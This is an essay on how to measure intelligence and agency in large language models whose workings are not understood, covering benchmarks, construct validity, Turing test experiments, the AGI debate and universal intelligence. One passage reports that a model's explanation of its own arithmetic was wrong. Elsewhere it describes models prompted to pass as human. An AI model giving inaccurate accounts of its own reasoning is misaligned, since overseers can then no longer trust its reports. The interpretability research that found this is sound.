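# Measuring Intelligence and Agency in AI Systems Whose Internal Workings Are Not Understood

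## What is measured, and what is unknown about the systems

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare LLMs by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People use those scores to draw conclusions about whether the systems can reason, are intelligent, or are agents with goals. But nobody, including the companies that build LLMs, fully understands how one arrives at its answers. A teacher marking an exam can assume that the pupil worked in roughly the way other pupils do, but someone scoring an LLM cannot assume this and must decide how much to conclude from the answers alone.

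### How developers train an LLM

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these systems into stages. Developers first collect and filter an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a network on this text. The network receives a passage and predicts the next word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Most parameters are "weights", the strengths of the connections between the network's units. Pre-training repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the largest networks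 have billions and possibly trillions of parameters.

A pre-trained network is good at continuing text but often bad at answering questions, so developers follow pre-training with post-training. They train the network on examples of the kind of answer they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if human raters prefer it or if a program confirms that it is correct, as with mathematics and code.

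Developers know a good deal about their systems. They wrote the training procedure, chose the objective, can print out every parameter, and usually have the data. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophy paper, points out that students in a first course often write the central training algorithm themselves. But it calls the finished network opaque, because no one can survey all the factors that govern its behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly says that the company's researchers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result.

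Researchers usually do not know which computation produced a given answer. To add 36 and 59, a network could recall a memorised sum, or it could add the columns and carry the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the activity inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a third method. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one. All three methods give 95, so the answer alone could not show which one the model had used, and the model's own explanation was wrong. Tracing every answer this way is impractical. Anthropic said at the time that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that understanding a prompt of a few dozen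 words took a person several hours.

Not knowing how these systems work internally weakens confident claims that they lack intelligence as much as confident claims that they have it. LLMs are trained to predict the next word, but a network can get better at predicting what follows "36 + 59 =" either by memorising sums or by learning to add. Knowing the training objective is therefore not enough to conclude that an LLM cannot be intelligent, and reading a fluent proof is not enough to conclude that the system reasons as a mathematician does.

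### Complexity and secrecy

A system is opaque when people can list its parameters but do not understand how it produces its outputs. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016), a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the scale and complexity of the algorithms. Education can remedy the lack of training, but not the secrecy or the complexity.

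Opacity caused by secrecy and opacity caused by complexity differ in whom they affect. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, takes this contrast from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A proprietary model is a black box to people without access to it, whereas a sufficiently complex model is a black box to everyone. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which affects only users and the people whose data a system processes, from black-box opacity, which affects experts too. Open-weight models show the difference, because anyone can download their parameters, but someone who has all of them still cannot say why the model gave the answer it did.

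Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even full access to the training process does not explain how a network learned what it learned. They treat training as a complex dynamical system in which small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, the updates feed back on one another, and the whole course of training depends on the particular data. Since removing these features would change how networks learn, they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. Their argument is mostly about training, though, and the finished network could turn out to be easier to understand than the process that produced it.

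In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reported that most individual neurons in modern models can now be understood. In preliminary audits of one model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the units examined had one main function. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), judged this an important update but not a sign that the larger problem will soon be solved. That seems right, because knowing what each part responds to is not enough to explain how a very large number of parts together produced a particular proof.

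Secrecy also makes test scores harder to interpret. If test questions or their answers were in a model's training data (called contamination), a high score may reflect memory. The developer can search the data for them, but outsiders often cannot, because companies disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, partly to protect trade secrets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). More disclosure would fix this problem but would not make the models less complex.

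### One mathematics test and what it stands for

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. A model earns the mark for a problem if its short answer exactly matches the key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to show the parts of a benchmark: a phenomenon that the makers want to measure (here, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores performance on the task.

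Mathematical reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, a property that we cannot observe directly and can only infer from indicators. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers had the same trouble measuring personality. They look for several kinds of evidence that a test is valid.

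| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the construct? | Word problems that take several steps look like a test of mathematical reasoning. |
| Content | Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct? | Grade-school problems leave out proof and nearly all higher mathematics. |
| Convergent | Do scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same construct? | Models that do well here should do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning. |
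| Discriminant | Do scores follow tests of different constructs less closely? | The ranking of models should look less like their ranking on a test of factual recall. |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an outside standard, or predict a result that matters? | A high scorer should make few mistakes when it works out real invoices. |

Face validity is the easiest of these to establish and the least informative, since a problem can look like a test of reasoning even if a model answers it from memory. Convergent validity is weak without discriminant validity, since two mathematics tests might agree only because both reward some side skill, such as replying in the required format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found such cases among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, where a shared scoring format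 predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

They also found benchmarks that seem to measure the wrong thing. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The 53 models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

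Another problem with borrowing these methods is that psychologists usually check a new test against one that has already been validated, and Desai and colleagues note that AI has few such tests, if any. Criterion validity can avoid this problem when the criterion is a real-world outcome. To establish the form that *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive, researchers check whether a score forecasts performance once people use the system.

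### From a score to intelligence or agency

If a model scores 95% on GSM8K, concluding that it is intelligent requires three inferences: from the score to an ability to solve grade-school word problems, from that ability to a general capability, and from that capability to intelligence or agency.

Inferring an ability from a test score assumes that the questions are a fair sample of their kind, that the answer key is right, that the questions were not in the model's training data, and that trivial changes to the questions would not affect performance. The last assumption has to be checked for LLMs, because Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted performance drastically. Examiners don't check it for children, since a child who can work out how many apples Tom has left can do the same for Sara. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory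 of Capability* (2025) traces such problems to assumptions about behaviour that AI testing inherited from the testing of humans.

A capability is what a system can do across a range of situations, so inferring one from right answers on a test assumes that whatever produced them will also work elsewhere. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence must grow with the gap between what was measured and what is claimed. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Claiming that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions requires little more support. Claiming that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert requires much more, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and a grasp of one's own thinking. A test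 can therefore support a modest claim even when it doesn't support a more ambitious one.

A person's success at one task often supports broader conclusions about their abilities, since someone who wins mathematics contests can usually also follow simple instructions. AI systems' abilities are less even. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. The report uses evidence gathered in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, but better performance does not by itself make their abilities even.

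The last inference, from capability to intelligence or agency, differs from the others because it depends on a definition of intelligence or agency, which more testing cannot supply. Someone who thinks intelligence is just broad capability can infer it almost directly from test results, but for someone who thinks it also matters how a system gets its answers, even a perfect score on every benchmark would not settle whether the system is intelligent.

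### Working definitions

Intelligence, as a first approximation, is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and accounts differ on what more it requires. A system can have one without the other. One that answers any question but otherwise does nothing may be highly intelligent without pursuing any goal. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent on some accounts, though it can't solve a wide range of problems. A score on the math benchmark GSM8K is therefore poor evidence about agency, even if it is good evidence about intelligence.

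The commercial use of "agent" makes the term less clear. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. In practice, a developer makes an AI agent by using extra software to connect an LLM to memory, a web browser and other tools, and giving it a task. The LLM can have the same parameters as one that answers questions in a chat window. So the assembled system may have agency even if the bare model lacks it, and anyone measuring agency should say which of the two they mean.

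### What a thing is and how one can tell

A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but it isn't the fever itself. Philosophers similarly distinguish constitutive claims, which are about what something is, from evidential claims, which are about how we can tell that it is present. "To be intelligent is to solve many kinds of problem" is a constitutive claim about intelligence, and "a high score on a varied set of tests is a good sign of intelligence" is an evidential one.

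A person can accept the second and reject the first. We judge other people intelligent from what they say and do, without looking at their brains, and we can do so while believing that intelligence is a matter of what goes on in the brain. But this inference from behaviour works well for humans partly because humans are built alike. It is much harder to say whether it works for an LLM when nobody knows how the LLM works.

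Four views of the matter recur in the literature:

- Good enough behaviour across a wide enough range of situations is sufficient evidence of intelligence or agency.
- A score counts as evidence only after researchers have shown that the test measures the construct.
- The internal process matters, so two systems that give the same answers may differ in whether they are intelligent or have goals.
- There is no observer-independent quantity to measure, because whether a system counts as intelligent or as an agent depends partly on the standpoint and purposes of whoever describes it.

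These four views can overlap. The demand for validated tests is an evidential claim, so it is compatible with the belief that the internal process matters. The first view has an evidential version and a constitutive version, and the constitutive version is much harder to defend.

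## The view that behaviour is sufficient evidence

People usually judge whether someone is intelligent by talking to them and watching what they can do. According to the first of the four views, the same kind of evidence is enough to judge whether a machine is intelligent, even if nobody knows how it works inside.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a game. Turing argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator, seated apart from a man and a woman, puts written questions to both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often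 if a machine took the man's part. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

The players in Turing's imitation game exchange only text, so a machine isn't penalised for lacking a face or a voice, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. He also wanted to admit machines whose engineers had used largely experimental methods and so could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked. LLMs fit that description well, and a test based only on answers is as easy to run on them as on a machine whose workings are understood.

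Turing treated success in the imitation game as good evidence of thinking, but not as a requirement for it. A machine might think so differently from us that it played badly, just as a man pretending to be a calculating machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well.

Turing used a comparison with other people to answer the objection that one could only be sure a machine thinks by being that machine. By the same reasoning, he replied, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. In practice, we instead follow what he called a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and anyone who refuses to extend it to a machine that behaves as people do should explain why the machine is different.

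### What happened when LLMs took the test

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the experiment with LLMs in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released results in 2025. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site, and they played 1,023 games that counted.

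Some of the models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They ran a second experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model.

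| System | Prompt | Minutes | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | None | 15 | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would correctly identify the machine half the time. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right in only 27% of games. Even with the minimal prompt, they were right in 64%, below Turing's 70%. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think LLMs have passed the test and are therefore intelligent, people who agree that LLMs have passed but not that this makes them intelligent, and people who deny that LLMs have passed. Jones and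 Bergen's results make the last position hard to defend, at least for short conversations with ordinary interrogators.

These Turing test results give much weaker support to the conclusion that LLMs are intelligent. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write computer programs and solve mathematics problems and ELIZA can do neither, so the test does not measure the ability to solve problems. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Turing may have foreseen a little of this, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets an answer that is wrong by 100.

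Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine could beat real people. They also doubt that simple tricks fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person answering at the same time. But seeming human is different from being intelligent, so the behavioural view needs evidence from many more kinds of task.

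### The argument from accumulated evidence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made such a case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February. (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and concluded that LLMs already had artificial general intelligence (AGI).

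The argument is an inference to the best explanation. A doctor who sees a patient with a fever, a cough and a particular rash diagnoses measles because it explains all three better than anything else. Similarly, general intelligence may be the best explanation for a system's ability to hold a conversation, prove theorems, write programs and give sensible practical advice. No single test has to be decisive, because the evidence adds up. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's understanding this way, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines by the same standard.

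They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first tier, the level of the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level, requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In early 2026 they judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They did not think the third was necessary, because few humans reach it and we do not call the rest unintelligent. They also did not require a system to be perfect, to master every field, or to think as humans do.

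Much of the commentary answers objections. Philosophers argued over these answers under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession.

One objection is that LLMs lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system has at least part of a world model if it can predict what would happen to a glass of water tipped over on Earth and on a space station. Ali Hasan objected on Daily Nous that this assumes producing the right answers is enough for understanding, which John Searle denied in his "Chinese room" argument.

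They concede that LLMs do not form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they say that intelligence does not require this kind of agency. If the Oracle of Delphi answered every question accurately but never spoke unless someone asked, we would still call it intelligent. Will Conner found this argument too quick. Some experts hold that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them, and the oracle example assumes that they are wrong. The example does seem to show that intelligence is different from initiative, but it doesn't show that a real system could become as capable as the oracle without ever learning to pursue goals, because it doesn't explain how the oracle came by its answers.

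The third objection is that LLMs have no bodies. Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not diminish when he could hardly move. Conner replied that Hawking still had a body. Daniel Story's objection is more awkward for Chen and colleagues, because their commentary defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent without having *general* intelligence. Chen and colleagues could answer that "almost all" leaves room for this exception, but then they need a way to say which exceptions are allowed. Behaviour can't settle that, because the disagreement is about which behaviour counts.

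They likewise compare LLMs' false assertions to humans' false memories. They accept that LLMs need far more examples than a child does, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. The chess example works if intelligence is what a system can do now, but less well if intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly, as many people would say it does.

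### Objections to relying on behaviour

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Benchmarks, they argue, test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train for them. They also cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and note that only a minority of firms had reported meaningful returns. This economic evidence is weak evidence about intelligence, though, because how much firms gain from a technology also depends on its price, on whether managers trust it and on how quickly they reorganise work around it.

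Their more general objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a similar result for LLMs. Models and humans rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same final rating. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans often became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

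This is a good reason to look beyond final answers, but behaviour is still useful evidence. The researchers found the difference by looking at more of it, namely how confident the models were when the evidence was poor. Further tests could likewise show the limits of a pigeon's grasp of photographs. Such tests can also count in an animal's favour. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. The bees then rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen move. We would expect a bee that was only copying to choose the same ball as the demonstrator. The experimenters therefore learned something about how the bees solved the task without looking inside their brains.

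Gilestro also thinks that people often discount behaviour because they have already decided what kind of thing can be intelligent. In 1772 eighteen prominent men in Boston examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman, because printers did not believe that an African could have written her poems. White poets did not routinely face such examinations. Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning and says that the wrongs are not comparable. As a safeguard, he proposes that sceptics about AI say in advance which result would change their minds, and that they choose one that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a human or an animal. This is a fair demand, and defenders of AI should also say which failures would count against their view.

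### Why a system's origin matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied differently on Daily Nous. He agreed that we judge intelligence from behaviour by inference to the best explanation, but said that such an inference must use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to tell you that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree. It would no longer be enough if you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitation apples and that the store might stock them. Similarly, we know that a person taking an exam has a human brain and presumably no phone, whereas an LLM was trained by engineers on an enormous amount of human writing. Maudlin thinks that treating the two differently is good reasoning rather than prejudice.

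Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone taking a test has the ability it is for, has memorised the answers, or has done neither. Ability and memorised answers each give a 0.9 chance of passing, and someone with neither has a 0.05 chance of passing by luck. Before the test, we give each explanation a probability, called a prior. If the person passes, we use Bayes' rule to update the priors, multiplying each by the chance of passing under that explanation and dividing each product by the sum of all three products.

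For a person, memorising the answers is unlikely, so let the priors be 0.30 for ability, 0.01 for memorised answers and 0.69 for neither. If the person passes, the probability of ability is

0.30 × 0.9 ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.05) = 0.27 ÷ 0.3135 ≈ 0.86.

For a model that may have met the questions in training, let the priors be 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The same pass now gives

0.30 × 0.9 ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.27 ÷ 0.645 ≈ 0.42.

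| Explanation | Person, before | Person, after a pass | Model, before | Model, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 30% | 86% | 30% | 42% |
| Memorised answers | 1% | 3% | 40% | 56% |
| Neither | 69% | 11% | 30% | 2% |

We started out equally confident that the person and the model had the ability, and they got the same result, but we should end up about twice as confident in the person. Maudlin is therefore right that we can judge the two by the same behaviour and still reach different conclusions.

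More tests of the same kind would hardly help. If the model may have memorised those answers too, each new pass is as likely under memorisation as under ability, so the odds stay at 40 to 30 in favour of memorisation. However many such tests the model passes, the probability of ability can never rise above 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%.

Testing the model on a problem that nobody has solved before can give much stronger evidence of ability. There is no known answer to memorise, so the chance of success by memory might drop from 0.9 to 0.01, which allows for an almost identical solution in some forgotten paper. If the model succeeds and the other chances stay the same, the probability of ability becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.004 + 0.015), or about 93%, and the probability of memorisation falls to about 1%. A 0.9 chance of success by ability is much too high for real unsolved problems, because even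 very able people nearly always fail at them. But the result depends only on the ratios between the three chances, so it would still be 93% if all three were a thousand times smaller.

A system's origin therefore matters most when its training could have prepared it for the test, and much less otherwise. Gilestro makes a related argument that many people would more readily call the same LLM intelligent if it had arrived on an alien probe with no record of how it was made. He accepts that the record of how an LLM was made is evidence, but asks how much it should count once other evidence has built up.

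Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, gives more weight to a system's origin and argues that human minds and language models are not directly comparable. But we cannot tell from the training objective which computations a model learned. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss LLMs as "just next-token predictors" need to justify this further.

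Maudlin goes beyond the Bayesian point. When another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever persuade him by itself, he said no, because a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same outputs without being intelligent. That argument about what intelligence is belongs with the view that the internal process matters. Someone can accept his point about origins without accepting this argument.

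### Problems that nobody had solved

When the two pieces in *Nature* appeared, AI had already helped to solve a few open mathematical problems, including some posed by Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were unimpressed, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these results mostly came from quickly searching through and recombining existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. In a discussion of the *Nature* commentary under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a commenter who had looked at new AI-assisted solutions also thought that they tended to use known techniques.

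Much stronger evidence arrived late in 2026. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, as *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of rule for moving the points of a space around) on a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not, so the answer is no. According to the same report, one of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer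 proof checkers.

These proofs are better evidence of intelligence than passing the Turing test. An interrogator may judge a witness to be human because it made a typo, but a proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows. The models also could not have memorised the solutions, because the problems had not been solved before. The invariant subspace result is the clearer evidence about AI itself, since people may have contributed much of a proof produced "with AI".

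Many of the best mathematicians had worked on both of these problems, so the suggestion that AI only solves problems mathematicians have neglected is out of date. The claim about recombining known techniques is harder to assess, because someone would have to study the proofs to see how new their ideas are, and human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing techniques. But if recombination can settle the Riemann hypothesis, calling something recombination is no longer a good reason to think it isn't intelligent.

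The proofs also make part of what Chen and colleagues said out of date, because AI has now reached their third tier, revolutionary discovery, in mathematics. They had placed the LLMs of early 2026 in the first two tiers and argued that no one should ask for the third.

The proofs don't establish how broad the systems' abilities are. Both are in mathematics, where a system can check its own work and developers can reward correct answers automatically during training. They provide little evidence about whether a model can judge a doubtful news source or notice that it doesn't know enough to answer. A system could also solve one famous problem after failing at many others, so measuring its reliability requires counting the failures too. Human mathematicians who prove great theorems can nearly always plan a journey or follow a conversation as well, but the abilities of AI systems are too uneven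 for us to assume the same of them. The case that AI has *general* intelligence therefore still depends mostly on how well it does across a wide range of more ordinary tasks.

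## Two formal definitions of intelligence based on behaviour

Anyone who says that a system does well across a wide range of tasks has to decide which tasks count, and how much. IQ tests don't help much, because they were designed for people. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that simple programs Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003 scored about as well on IQ tests as a person would. Two formal definitions are meant to do better. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success across every environment that a computer could simulate, while François Chollet defines it as efficiency in learning new skills.

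### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition they condensed from those of psychologists and AI researchers. In their mathematical version, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins them if it guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way, because the reward can depend on anything.

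Legg and Hutter call an agent's overall score its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

- π is the agent, and μ is any environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because a program would have to list them.
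- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits these numbers equally well and continues with 58. We choose 10 because its rule is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want agents that reason this way to do well on average.

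*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some merit. The weights must shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, but many sets of weights do that, including some unrelated to simplicity.

The formula describes the agent only by how it acts, given what has happened so far. The agent could be a neural network or a person pressing buttons, so in principle someone could score an LLM without knowing how it works. Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous table of stored answers would be highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They count Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as much less intelligent than a very simple program that records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue is useless in nearly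 every environment other than chess.

### How the choice of reference machine changes the score

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns a reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere, so its score is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist earns 0.5 in each, so its score is lower, at (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.5 = 0.4375.

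But the length of a program depends on the language in which someone writes it. Legg and Hutter measure it on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Another machine might have a built-in command that makes C very short to describe, and might need a longer program for A. Suppose it reverses the complexities:

| Agent | Reward in A, B, C | Score if K = 1, 2, 3 | Score if K = 3, 2, 1 |
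|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

Now the generalist is far ahead, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Changing the machine can only change K by a limited amount, because a program for one machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it. The translator has a fixed length, so it hardly matters when we measure the complexity of a very long string. It matters much more here because K is in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change how agents compare, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

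In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Suppose an environment never gives any reward to agents that start with AIXI's first action, and always gives the maximum reward to agents that start with a different one. On a new reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter used a similar construction to show that on some machines an agent that does nothing comes as close as you like to the top score.

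Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. An agent that did would rank higher whatever machine was used. The proof works because, for any agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes its rival for acting differently.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and it is hard to imagine anyone seriously adopting one. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't help much, because someone still has to choose the standard. The result shows that universal intelligence is relative to a choice of machine that the mathematics doesn't determine, though it doesn't show that every ranking is arbitrary in practice.

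### Why nobody can calculate it, and what researchers do instead

Even with a fixed machine, no program can calculate K in every case. If one could, we could use it to write a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, that searches for a string with a complexity above one million bits and prints the first one it finds. But by definition no program that short can print such a string, so a program that always calculates K can't exist. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable method can guarantee an answer within any fixed margin of error.

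Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) uses randomly sampled programs for one simple reference machine as test environments. It ranked some known learning algorithms sensibly, though only on that machine and minor variants of it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, as when averaging benchmark scores.

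Another substitute, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This quantity is computable because once we know one program that works, we can give up on any other that runs too long to beat it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses it to set the difficulty of sequence puzzles, with an LLM as the reference machine. The programs are descriptions in English, and a description takes few bits if the LLM assigns its words high probability. One sequence, which begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, gives the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols in order. An LLM that can reproduce the periodic table needs only a short hint, whereas a bare machine would need a program that spelled out the letters, so the sequence's complexity depends on the reference machine.

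Hernández-Orallo's system generated 151 sequences, of which 51 passed every check, including a check that no comparably simple rule led to a different continuation. Twelve LLMs tried to continue them, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (a rank correlation of −0.79). When a smaller LLM served as the reference machine, only 32 sequences passed, and their calculated difficulties tended to be higher. So the theory can produce a working test, but the scores depend on the reference machine. The test also covers only continuing sequences, while universal intelligence is about acting in environments.

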